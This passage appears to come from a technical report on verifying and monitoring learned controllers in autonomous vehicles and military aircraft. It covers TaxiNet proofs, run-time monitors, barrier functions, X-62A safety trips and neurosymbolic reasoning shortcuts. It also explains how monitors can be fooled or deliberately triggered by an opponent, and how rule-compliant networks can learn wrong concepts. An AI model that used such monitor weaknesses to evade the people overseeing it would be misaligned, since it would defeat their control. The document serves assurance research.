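A vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the line is within 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 metres after one step and within 0.55 metres after two. The bound approaches 0.4 metres with further steps. The set of possible states after one step lies inside the starting set, so every later step begins in a state that the calculation has already covered, and the proof holds for unlimited time.

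With a real network in the loop, tools cannot track the exact set, so they enclose it in a larger, simpler one. A crude enclosure quickly becomes useless. In the example, the correction lies between −0.7 and 0.7 metres. A tool that treated the offset and the correction as unrelated would calculate a maximum offset of 1.7 metres after one step and 2.75 metres after two, although the true bound shrinks. Interval arithmetic loses precision in the same way on a single network, but in a loop the loss compounds at every step.

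This keeps the systems small. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a tool called CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 comparison of tools for control loops with neural networks. CLIPPER reached a verdict on an aircraft model with 12 state variables, one of the largest problems in the set, which an established tool, CORA, left undecided. CORA was faster on some of the other problems. The tests covered only the moments when the controller acts, not the time between them.

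A camera makes the problem much larger. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels has 216,000 values, and no formula gives the picture a camera will take from a given spot in a given light.

### Proofs that leave a condition for the network

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids modelling the camera by splitting the loop in two. One part contains the controller and the vehicle's motion, which engineers can describe precisely. The other contains the camera and the network. The rule has two premises:

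1. If the camera and network satisfy an assumption A, the whole system meets its safety requirement.
2. The camera and network satisfy A.

Therefore the whole system meets its requirement.

An engineer can derive the assumption about the network from the proof, without examining the network's internals. In the centre-line example, the engineer can leave the maximum estimation error unspecified and solve for it. The offset stays within 1 metre if 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × |δ| ≤ 1, which means |δ| ≤ 1. So the network must never misjudge the offset by more than 1 metre.

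*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) illustrates the rule with a car at a traffic light. Engineers can prove that the car stops within three seconds once the classifier reports red, but they must also show that the classifier reports red whenever the light is red. The paper proposes to prove this separately for each region around a cluster of known inputs, and to add a guard that triggers a fail-safe action whenever an input falls outside every proved region. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, the method proved 177 regions. With camera images, the proved regions would probably cover so few of the images a car encounters that the guard would trigger the fail-safe action almost all the time.

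Other researchers settle for bounding the vision system's error and support the bound, which they call a perception contract, with data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) combines such a safety analysis with a check of whether the analysed model fits the place where the system will operate, and both results are probabilities.

### The aircraft-taxiing case study

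Boeing built an experimental system, TaxiNet, for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. A camera on the wing photographs the taxiway, and a 24-layer network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. Several teams have analysed the system with different methods, so it is useful for comparing what each method can establish.

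In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used a flight simulator to search for failures. They varied the time of day, the weather and the starting position, and required the aircraft to get within 1.5 metres of the centre line in ten seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended. The aircraft met this requirement in 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. The network performed poorly in early-morning light, at a crossing runway and when the aircraft cast a shadow on clear afternoons. Every failed run succeeded when the team replaced the network's estimates with the true values, so the network was responsible for all the failures. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 83 per cent and cut departures from the runway to 0.6 per cent, but the aircraft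 still went off course at the crossing.

The search found real faults but could not show that none remained. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) set out to prove properties that hold on every run. Their requirements were looser, asking only that the aircraft stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the right heading. Their model divides the aircraft's position and heading into three bands each. At each step the controller orders left, right or straight on, and each order moves the aircraft in exactly one way. The model allows the network to return any estimate, however wrong.

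A model checker first confirmed that the aircraft never breaks either limit if every estimate is right. The researchers then computed the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the network's outputs that keeps the aircraft safe. With three position bands, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, the assumption had seven, and the computation took less than a tenth of a second. With 101 bands, the model had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

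The same method produces requirements for individual images. For example, if the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and pointing well to the right, the network is allowed to give any of three answers: right of the line and pointing right, right of the line and pointing straight, or near the line and pointing right. Two of these are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command. Boeing has used such conditions to help set requirements for the network.

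Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption, because the network is too complex and no one can model the camera and the weather precisely. They guarantee instead that, in the model, the aircraft never breaks the limits if a monitor compares the estimates with the assumption and aborts the run at the first breach. However, the chance of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, more slowly if the network is more accurate. Even if the chance were only 0.1 per cent per step, 63 per cent of runs would be aborted within 1,000 steps.

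The proof also depends on the aircraft moving exactly as ordered. The monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach in the model. Since every order has a single possible effect, the monitor can calculate the aircraft's true position from the orders alone. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind or a slipping tyre would make the calculated position diverge from the true one, and the theorem would no longer apply.

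A companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), used measured error frequencies instead of the worst case. The researchers ran the network on 11,108 images from Boeing and counted its mistakes. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network put it in the right heading band 67.5 per cent of the time. The researchers used these frequencies in a model of the loop to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. They also added a guard, a set of rules that check certain neurons for activity that tends to accompany large errors. The guard accepted 82.1 per cent of the images, and on those the share of correct headings rose from 70 to 76 per cent.

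If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. If the images are independent, the chance of ten failures is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But successive pictures taken in the same fog are not independent and could all fail. The analysis also assumes that conditions in use match those in the data set, and its confidence intervals leave out every kind of mistake that the data did not contain. The network never reported "right" in the 2,101 images with the aircraft pointing left, but by the 3/n rule, the true rate of that mistake could still be 0.14 per cent.

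Later work has addressed some of these weaknesses. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) splits the TaxiNet images into bright and dark and analyses each set separately, which handles a change of light if images are available for both conditions. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model of the images. It compares this model with real held-out images for taxiing and for a car's emergency braking, and carries out verification for the braking system. The proof covers only the images that the model can produce, as it would with any image generator.

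### Run-time monitors

If nobody can prove that a learned component always behaves well, engineers can limit the damage when it does not. A run-time monitor of the usual design has four parts:

- a learned controller, which does the work and which nobody has to verify
- a backup controller, simple enough to verify
- a safe set, containing the states from which the backup can provably keep the vehicle out of danger
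- a switching rule, which gives control to the backup before the vehicle can leave the safe set

The safe set excludes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but failure can no longer be prevented. A vehicle ten metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second has not crashed, but no backup can prevent the crash. The rule must therefore switch early enough for the backup to work.

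Suppose the backup simply brakes. A vehicle moving at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If the monitor checks the situation every Δt seconds, the vehicle may also travel v·Δt before the next check. The monitor must therefore switch when the distance to the obstacle falls to

v·Δt + v²/(2a).

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and a check every 0.1 seconds, this distance is 42 metres, of which 2 are travelled between checks and 40 while braking. If the sensor can be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor must switch when the measured distance is 47 metres, because the true distance may be only 42.

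Each number in the formula is an assumption of the proof. On a wet road that allows braking of only 4 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 52 metres, and a monitor set to 47 would act too late. The formula also assumes that the learned controller does not accelerate between checks. If it can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the distance before allowing for sensor error rises from 42 to about 43.2 metres. Speed has a much larger effect. At 40 metres per second, without that acceleration, the distance is 164 metres, almost four times the original 42, so a margin that is long enough at one speed can be far too short at a higher one.

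The US Air Force has used the same idea for years without a neural network. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes control if the pilot is about to fly into the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the pilot as the complex "black box" and the automatic system as the transparent part that supervises the pilot. The paper presents run-time assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks directly.

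The monitor needs reliable measurements of its own. If it gets the distance to obstacles from the same camera-based neural network that steers the vehicle, it will also miss any obstacle the network misses. A separate radar or laser scanner makes a shared mistake less likely. No simple independent sensor exists for a requirement such as "do not engage civilians", so monitors enforce physical limits much better than limits that depend on recognition.

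### Shields and barrier functions

Two refinements correct individual commands instead of handing over control completely.

Engineers developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In operation, a shield blocks any action that could lead out of a set of safe states. Finding this set requires a model with a finite number of states and actions. A computer first discards the forbidden states. It then discards every state in which no available action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to discard.

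For example, suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall on a grid. Its speed is the number of squares it moves per step, and it can change that speed by at most one before each move. At speed 3 and five squares from the wall, it can speed up, keep its speed or slow down. If it keeps its speed, it ends up two squares from the wall but needs three to stop, because it must still move two squares and then one. Speeding up would be worse. If it slows to 2, it ends up three squares from the wall and needs only one to stop. The shield therefore permits only slowing down. Six squares from the wall, it would also permit the vehicle to keep its speed.

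The calculation covers all future steps, but the number of states grows quickly with every added variable. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that a shield checks the controller's actions, whereas their taxiing monitor checks the network's estimates and can catch an error earlier.

Control barrier functions suit continuous motion. An engineer chooses a function h that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it, and requires every command to satisfy

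rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The smaller h gets, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A vehicle that starts inside the safe set therefore never leaves it.

For the braking vehicle, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the obstacle. This is the room left over after an emergency stop. With u for the commanded acceleration, the condition becomes

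u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

At 20 metres per second, with a = 5 and α = 1 per second, the result depends on the distance:

| Distance to obstacle | Room left over (h) | Permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | 0: hold speed or brake |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s²: brake at half strength or harder |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s²: brake fully |

The simple monitor does nothing until 42 metres and then brakes fully, while the barrier function starts to restrict the learned controller much earlier and more gently. At each moment, a small optimisation program picks the permitted command closest to the controller's own. This takes little computing time, even for systems far too large for a shield. The difficulty is finding h, because the condition must always leave at least one command that the engine, brakes or rudder can carry out. Such a function can be hard to construct for a manoeuvring aircraft.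 The table also assumes continuous control, so a computer that acts only every 0.1 seconds needs an extra margin.

### The Assured Autonomy demonstrations

The Assured Autonomy programme combined proof before use with monitoring during use, an approach DARPA calls "continual assurance". DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports demonstrations on three kinds of vehicle after the first 18 months.

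For the air demonstration, UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on aircraft taxiing. They tested their tools in simulation and on a small aircraft. When an obstacle appeared during a live run, the assurance software detected it and steered the aircraft around it. When someone obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely.

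On land, HRL Laboratories worked with an Army vehicle centre on the Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle. The team had computer-checked safety proofs for models of the learned components, and a monitor that measured how far the real vehicle deviated from the model. The MRZR had to follow a planned path and avoid obstacles, which it did using a learned component that separated laser-scanner points on the ground from points on objects. The team had verified some mathematical properties of that component.

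Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected a structure on the seabed without an earlier map of the area. The vehicle needed much less time and energy than with detailed step-by-step instructions, and it combined what would usually be several missions into one.

These demonstrations show that teams could build the methods into working vehicles and that the monitors reacted to the faults the teams staged. DARPA's report gives no failure rates. The agency's programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said the technology needed important further work before anyone could deploy it. He listed better coverage of hazards and robustness to changes in the environment among the next tasks.

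The HRL monitor is the part most relevant to the dispute over proofs, because it tests an assumption while the vehicle is moving. The software company Galois took a related approach in the same programme. Its *Assured Learning* describes run-time software that reassesses the level of assurance when a design-time assumption fails, then warns the user or changes the system's behaviour.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

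Enforcement has been tested on a fighter, the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, learned software agents flew it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that work.

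In September 2023 the agents fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in a little over a second. Pilots on board could switch the agent off but never had to during the dogfights. The Air Force has kept the winner secret.

The agents had learned in billions of simulated runs. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that those simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe and that developers added such limits before the live flights. Without those limits, an agent could have won in simulation with turns that would break a real aircraft.

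The team trained and tested the agents for compliance with flight limits, collision avoidance and combat training rules, but nobody proved that the agents would always comply. The Department of Defense's summary, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), describes the team's work as coming "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy". James Valpiani, who commanded the school, said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

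Safety relied on enforcement by a system of "safety trips", which The Air Current says was proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said the team left this system unchanged when it installed the "completely unproven" agents, and that every test was therefore no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. TWZ instead describes the safety trips as part of the agents, but Gray's account is more direct and fits the aircraft's long history of testing experimental controllers. The difference matters because a limit inside software that engineers rewrite almost daily gives much weaker protection than one outside it.

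The clean record over 21 flights is much better evidence for the architecture than for the agents. Engineers could replace an agent repeatedly without repeating the safety case, because the part that kept the aircraft safe did not change. The evidence for any one agent is weaker because the software kept changing. Even if all 21 flights had tested the same agent, the method used earlier for clean test records would only put the chance of a pilot intervention below about 13 per cent per flight. The record also covers only pilots switching the agent off, not automatic trips.

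Learned agents also flew an aircraft with no pilot on board to take over. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* reports a three-hour flight under a "multi-layer safety framework" on 25 July 2023, before the X-62A's dogfights. Later tests added real sensors, and in April 2026 the X-62A flew with an infrared sensor that sent live data to an AI agent. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights.

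According to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a parallel test series that month included improved safety rules that stop an autonomous vehicle from breaking limits its users set. By September 2026, AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights within visual range, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* names combat beyond visual range as the next step. In such combat, an agent depends on sensors to find and identify its opponent, so more of its safety will depend on facts that a monitor cannot easily check.

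### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The argument for combining learning with logic includes the premise that logic covers every case within its assumptions. Critics accept this but doubt that it helps much, because a proof about a vehicle is about a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. The taxiing study supports them, since it could prove a theorem about an aircraft that always moves as ordered but could not model the camera or the weather.

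Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme backed by the British government's research agency ARIA, is trying to improve the models. It aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical digital and physical systems. In the approach that ARIA's *Funded projects* describes, people, and later AI systems, write a "world model" and a specification in a formal language. A proof certificate then shows that a controller combined with the world model meets the specification, and a program can check the certificate efficiently.

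The programme's plans contain two replies to the critics. First, a model need not be exact if it errs on the safe side. ARIA wants languages that can "soundly over approximate" a system, meaning that the model includes everything the real system can do, and perhaps more. An engineer who does not know the state of the road can let the braking rate be anything from 3 to 5 metres per second squared. The proof then has to hold for the worst value, and the switching distance in the earlier example grows from 42 to 69 metres. The guarantee holds for any braking rate in that range, but the vehicle brakes earlier than it usually needs to.

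Second, specifications can include probabilities, so a team can state how uncertain it is. This helps with weather and worn brakes, whose frequencies can be measured, but much less with an opponent, who can change tactics as soon as the old frequencies become known.

Over-approximation also works less well when the model has to include people's intentions. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second cannot reach a ship 5 kilometres away in less than 20 seconds, whoever is flying it. A model that relies only on such physical limits is safe to assume, but it treats every airliner within range as a possible attacker. To distinguish airliners from attackers, the model needs assumptions about how airline pilots and attackers behave, and assumptions of this kind failed in the Patriot incidents.

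AI agents could make modelling much less work, as they have already done for proofs. They could also search for situations that a model leaves out. But whether the model matches the world remains an empirical question, and ARIA's programme description explains what its tools should do without giving results from a system in the field. One of the programme's funding calls is for cybersecurity, where much of what must be modelled is code that a tool can read.

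Engineers can also check assumptions while the system is running, as HRL's monitor did. This catches deviations that the sensors measure and that develop slowly enough for a response, but not an obstacle that no sensor detects.

Together, the replies work well for requirements about a vehicle's own motion, such as the X-62A's flight limits, where the physics is well understood and there is room for safety margins. For requirements that depend on who a contact is or what it intends to do, the critics are right so far, because nobody has a model that is both inclusive enough to trust and precise enough to use.

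### When there is no safe fallback

Every monitor needs a safe backup, which was easy to provide in the demonstrations. The taxiing aircraft could stop, and the X-62A could level out and return control to its pilot. Critics reply that many tactical choices have no safe backup. According to DefenseScoop, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that people could supervise an AI in air combat but would lose if they tried to intervene. His reason was that a very good pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, and the machine needs far less.

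An automatic monitor solves part of this problem because it works as fast as the controller it supervises. Choosing what it should switch to is harder. Handing a stabilised aircraft to a pilot is safe over a test range, but in a dogfight it could get the pilot killed. A barrier function is better suited to such cases because it changes a command only as much as the safety limit requires and leaves the learned controller in control during the fight. Designers can also use an older, well-tested controller as the backup instead of stopping the system completely.

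An opponent may also exploit the fallback. In the Assured Autonomy demonstration, the aircraft stopped when someone obscured its camera. Stopping is the right response on an airfield, but an enemy who knew that a column of vehicles would respond the same way could halt it with smoke. Designers therefore have to consider that an opponent may trigger the backup deliberately, and account for the harm each switch would do.

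The objection is strongest for decisions to fire, because holding fire, the obvious backup, can let a real missile kill the people the system was supposed to protect.

A simple calculation shows why no default is right in every situation. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 20 people, firing would always stop it, and mistakenly shooting down an airliner would kill 290, as it did in 1988. If p is the probability that the contact is a missile, holding fire would kill an average of 20p people and firing would kill an average of 290(1 − p). Holding fire is therefore less deadly unless p exceeds 290/310, or about 94 per cent. If the contact could only be a missile or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two, the threshold falls to 2/22, or about 9 per cent.

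Defenders of monitors can reply that these cases call for enforcing a different requirement. A monitor can still block any engagement order that lacks an officer's approval or falls outside an assigned area, and a commander can accept the drawbacks of those limits in advance. The monitor can also enforce a threshold on p. But p comes from a classifier whose errors only tests can measure, and the threshold depends on how a commander weighs the lives at risk and on whether the law permits an attack. A proof can guarantee that the system applies the threshold it was given, but not that the threshold is right for the battle.

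## Training neural networks and logical rules together

A run-time monitor corrects a network from outside without changing its training. Neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, also use the rules during training. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a network estimates concepts (facts such as "this vehicle carries a medical marking") and a set of rules turns them into a decision.

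Joint training is attractive because developers may need to label only the decisions. An archive might record that a crew held fire on a vehicle, but not whether they did so because it had a red cross on its roof or because it was a civilian lorry. If a rule connects these facts to the decision, training can use the recorded decision to adjust the networks that estimate the facts.

### One rule and two estimates

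Take the rule "hold fire if the vehicle carries a medical marking or is a civilian vehicle", and suppose that these are the only reasons to hold. One network puts the probability of a medical marking at 0.3, and another puts the probability of a civilian vehicle at 0.4. If the two facts are independent, the four possible combinations have these probabilities:

| Medical marking | Civilian vehicle | Probability | Hold fire? |
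|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | No |

The first three rows add up to 0.58, which is also 1 − 0.7 × 0.6.

The training algorithm needs the gradient of this result, which is the rate at which the result changes with each estimate. If p is the first estimate and q is the second, the probability of "hold fire" is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Its gradient is 1 − q = 0.6 for the first estimate and 1 − p = 0.7 for the second, so raising the first estimate by 0.01 raises the result by 0.006. The algorithm passes these gradients back through the two networks and adjusts their weights, raising both estimates if the archive records that the crew held fire and lowering them if it records that there was no reason to hold.

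Training raises the civilian estimate more because it started higher. Once it reaches 0.95, the gradient for the marking estimate is only 0.05, and the marking network almost stops learning from such images. This happens even if the vehicle is a military ambulance, which carries the marking but is not civilian.

Independence is also an assumption. The correct result would be 0.4 if every marked vehicle were civilian and 0.7 if none were.

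### Penalties, programs and logical neurons

The simplest design adds a penalty to the quantity that training reduces. The semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the concepts fit the recorded decision. Here it is −ln 0.58, or about 0.54, and it would fall to 0.01 if both estimates rose to 0.9. Training then minimises

total loss = ordinary error + μ × semantic loss,

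where the developer chooses the weight μ. The network has its own output for "hold fire", and in operation the system reads that output without consulting the rule. Nothing stops it from reporting a medical marking at 0.9 and "hold fire" at 0.2. Training makes such contradictions rarer, but even a penalty of exactly zero on the training data guarantees nothing about new data.

Logic Tensor Networks also train with a penalty, calculated using fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The usual version replaces "a or b" with a + b − ab, which again gives 0.58. But fuzzy values can differ from probabilities. "Marking or marking" means the same as "marking", but its fuzzy value is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51 instead of 0.3. The way an engineer phrases a rule can therefore change what the network learns.

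DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a programming language in which an engineer writes if-then rules and specifies which facts get their probabilities from a neural network. The program applies the rules both in training and in operation. It calculates the probability of each decision as in the table above, giving zero weight to any combination that breaks a rule. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, so DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a more compact calculation, but large rule sets can still require a lot of computation.

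Abductive learning starts from the recorded decision. In the example, the most likely combination is "neither", which contradicts a record that the crew held fire. The system looks for the nearest combination that would explain the record and trains the networks using that combination as the label. "Marking only" and "civilian only" each differ from "neither" by one fact, so the designer needs a way to choose between them, and a wrong choice trains the networks on a false label.

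In Logical Neural Networks, which IBM researchers introduced in 2020, each unit acts as a connective such as "and" or "or". A basic "or" unit adds its inputs and caps the sum at 1, so the example gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. This is the familiar neuron in another form, since

min(1, p + q) = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q).

Training can change how much each input counts, but the design restricts the weights so that clearly true or false inputs still give the answer that ordinary logic requires. Without this restriction, the weight on "marking" could fall to 0.5. A medical marking that was certainly present would then give only 0.5, and the unit would no longer behave like "or". Units can also carry a lower and an upper bound on how true a statement is. If smoke hides the side of the vehicle, the marking could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the unit returns a range from 0.4 to 1. The training penalty makes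 contradictions between rules and data less likely but does not rule them out.

| Design | Role of the rule in operation | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | None | Only encouraged |
| Logic Tensor Networks | The system picks the decision that best fits its likeliest concepts | Usually, but sometimes no decision fits |
| DeepProbLog | The rule calculates the decision | Guaranteed, given the estimated concepts |
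| Abductive learning | The rule derives the decision from the likeliest concepts | Guaranteed, given the estimated concepts |
| Logical Neural Networks | The units calculate the decision | Guaranteed for each unit when its inputs are clearly true or false; consistency between rules only encouraged |

Such a guarantee still allows different decisions. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of the three reasons to hold fire, gets 0.58, and recommends holding. Abductive learning and Logic Tensor Networks start from the most likely combination, "neither" at 0.42, and find no reason to hold. Both answers comply with the rule. Adding up the possibilities is clearly better when failing to detect a civilian is the worse mistake.

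### Right decisions from the wrong concepts

The guarantees in the table all depend on the estimated concepts, and training on decisions alone may not teach a network the right concepts. The rule in the example treats the two concepts alike, so estimates of 0.4 and 0.3 give the same 0.58 as 0.3 and 0.4. If the "marking" output responds to civilian lorries and the "civilian" output to red crosses, every decision is still correct, and no amount of data labelled only "hold" or "no reason to hold" will reveal the swap.

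Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut: the system's decisions are accurate and comply with its rules, but its concepts are wrongly linked to the world. The swap is only one example. The system should hold fire in three real situations, and the networks can represent each one with any of the three output combinations that lead to "hold". That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 schemes that fit every label, of which 26 are wrong. In one of the wrong schemes, the "marking" output activates for every protected vehicle and the "civilian" output never activates.

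Marconato and colleagues accept that a shortcut doesn't matter if users only want accurate decisions under the same rule, but it can cause wrong decisions when the rule changes. In their example, a driving system confuses pedestrians with red lights and correctly stops for both. If engineers reuse it in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, it could drive on with people in the road. A military checkpoint system that confused civilian vehicles with medically marked ones would have a similar problem after an order to search the civilian vehicles but let the medical ones pass. Commanders revise their rules of engagement as an operation develops, so a shortcut that was harmless at first may later cause wrong decisions.

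Shortcuts also undermine formal verification. A prover could correctly show that the system always holds fire when its "marking" output is on, but if that output responds to civilian lorries instead of markings, the proof does not guarantee that the system will hold fire on ambulances.

Training on rules without decision labels leaves even more room for error. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes networks that satisfy "if P then Q" by always predicting that P is false. For example, a network could satisfy "if marked, hold fire" by never reporting a medical marking.

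### How common shortcuts are

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, counted the shortcuts, or wrong schemes that the rules allow, in eight benchmark tasks and found at least one in each. Requiring every output to stand for a different concept eliminated the shortcuts in two tasks, both of them digit arithmetic. The two driving tasks each had at least 10,000 shortcuts, the limit of the count.

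The researchers then tried to remove the shortcuts by adding statements that fix the meaning of one output at a time. Most of the digit tasks needed one such statement. One driving task needed 21, one for each of its outputs, so every output's meaning had to be specified by hand. The other driving task still had shortcuts after 100 rounds.

These counts describe what the rules permit, and a network might still learn the intended concepts. For each of the four tasks without digits, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial examples, and a full training set would rule out some of the schemes. The check is fast enough to run before training. Each one took about half a second or less, although in the worst case the problem is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

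Experiments suggest that trained networks do take shortcuts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained four kinds of system on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The benchmark leaves out many combinations of digits, which makes shortcuts more likely. The systems identified between 3 and 13 per cent of the individual digits correctly, while random guessing would get 10 per cent. CCN+ scored lowest even though its design guarantees compliance with its rules, so such a guarantee is not evidence that a system has learned the right concepts.

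### Remedies

The direct remedy is to label some of the concepts, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia looked for a way to do this with very few labels. Their networks convert each image into a list of numbers, and the average of the lists for a concept's labelled examples serves as that concept's prototype. The closer a new image's list is to a prototype, the higher the probability the network assigns to that concept. During training, the rules and the distances to the prototypes both influence each adjustment to the networks, so images that look like a labelled "4" tend to be classified as "4".

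The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which penalises both missed concepts and false alarms. These are the results for DeepProbLog:

| Task | Labelled images | No remedy | Pretraining on the labels | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 4% | 55% | 96% |
| Coloured shapes | 9 | 25% | 91% | 94% |
| Driving scenes | 126 | 8% | 5% | 16% |

Prototypes made a large difference for digits. For shapes, most of the gain came from the labels, since ordinary pretraining on the same images, with altered copies added, did almost as well. On real driving scenes, the improvement was small compared with the variation between runs, and a system with an F1 score of 16 per cent is still wrong about most concepts. In the shapes task, leaving one concept unlabelled reduced the score from 94 to 65 per cent, and leaving two unlabelled reduced it to 42 per cent. Military data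 sets often lack concept labels for rare classes.

Other remedies need fewer labels or none. Developers can train a second network to reconstruct the image from the concepts, which prevents the first from merging two different digits into one. This does not prevent a swap, because swapped concepts contain the same information. Developers can also encourage the network to use all its concepts about equally often. On the digits task, Andolfi and Giunchiglia found that DeepProbLog scored below 10 per cent with either of these methods alone, or with only the "4"s and "9"s labelled. Combining those labels with the equal-use method raised its score to 96 per cent, but all three methods together brought a system with semantic loss to only 35 per cent.

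A second decision that treats the concepts differently can help too. Suppose the archive also records whether a checkpoint searched each vehicle, and the rule is to search civilian vehicles that carry no medical marking. The two decisions together now identify civilian vehicles without a marking, leaving just "marking only" and "both" indistinguishable. The number of wrong schemes therefore drops from 26 to 3, all of which get the marking right. Marconato and colleagues report that training on several tasks has eliminated shortcuts in digit arithmetic, but list it as untested on driving scenes. Researchers have tried four other remedies on those scenes, including concept labels and prototypes, and none prevented every shortcut.

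If developers cannot remove a shortcut, they can at least make the system uncertain about the affected concepts. A method called BEARS trains several networks to fit the same decisions with different concepts, then averages them. Where the networks differ on a concept, the average is close to 50 per cent, which serves as a warning to the user. In the example, one network might output "civilian only" and another "marking only", both with certainty. Each concept then averages 0.5. A system that treated these averages as independent would calculate the probability of "hold" as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, even though both networks assign it a probability of 1. To avoid this error, a system has to track how its concepts vary together, which many current designs do not do.

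The main advantage of joint training is that it reduces labelling, but it saves the most when developers have few concept labels, which is also when shortcuts are most likely. With plenty of concept labels, engineers could train an ordinary classifier and apply the rules afterwards. Joint training seems most useful between these extremes, when a few reliable labels establish what each concept means and the rules help the network learn from a much larger set of recorded decisions. Large general-purpose models could supply more concept labels cheaply, though Marconato and colleagues warn that the models' mistakes would enter the training data.

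### DARPA's ANSR programme

ANSR is DARPA's attempt to build such systems for military use. Its call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), argues much as Grosof does that learned systems are hard to assure and that hand-written rules cope badly with the variety of the real world. It adds that engineers can repair a defect in a learned system only by retraining, which may not remove the defect, and that a vehicle whose run-time monitor keeps switching to the backup may never complete its mission. To argue against relying on rules alone, DARPA cites Cyc, a knowledge base with tens of millions of rules that still falls short on many real tasks.

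The agency hypothesises that many failures of learned systems come from a lack of background knowledge and from treating each data set as unrelated to the others. If so, combining learning with rules should help a system cope with new situations as well as comply with its orders. In its call, the agency also described the trend towards ever larger models as unsustainable. That judgement now looks wrong, since companies have kept scaling up and their models have kept improving. The related point that military users often have little data and computing power still holds.

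DARPA calls a system trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

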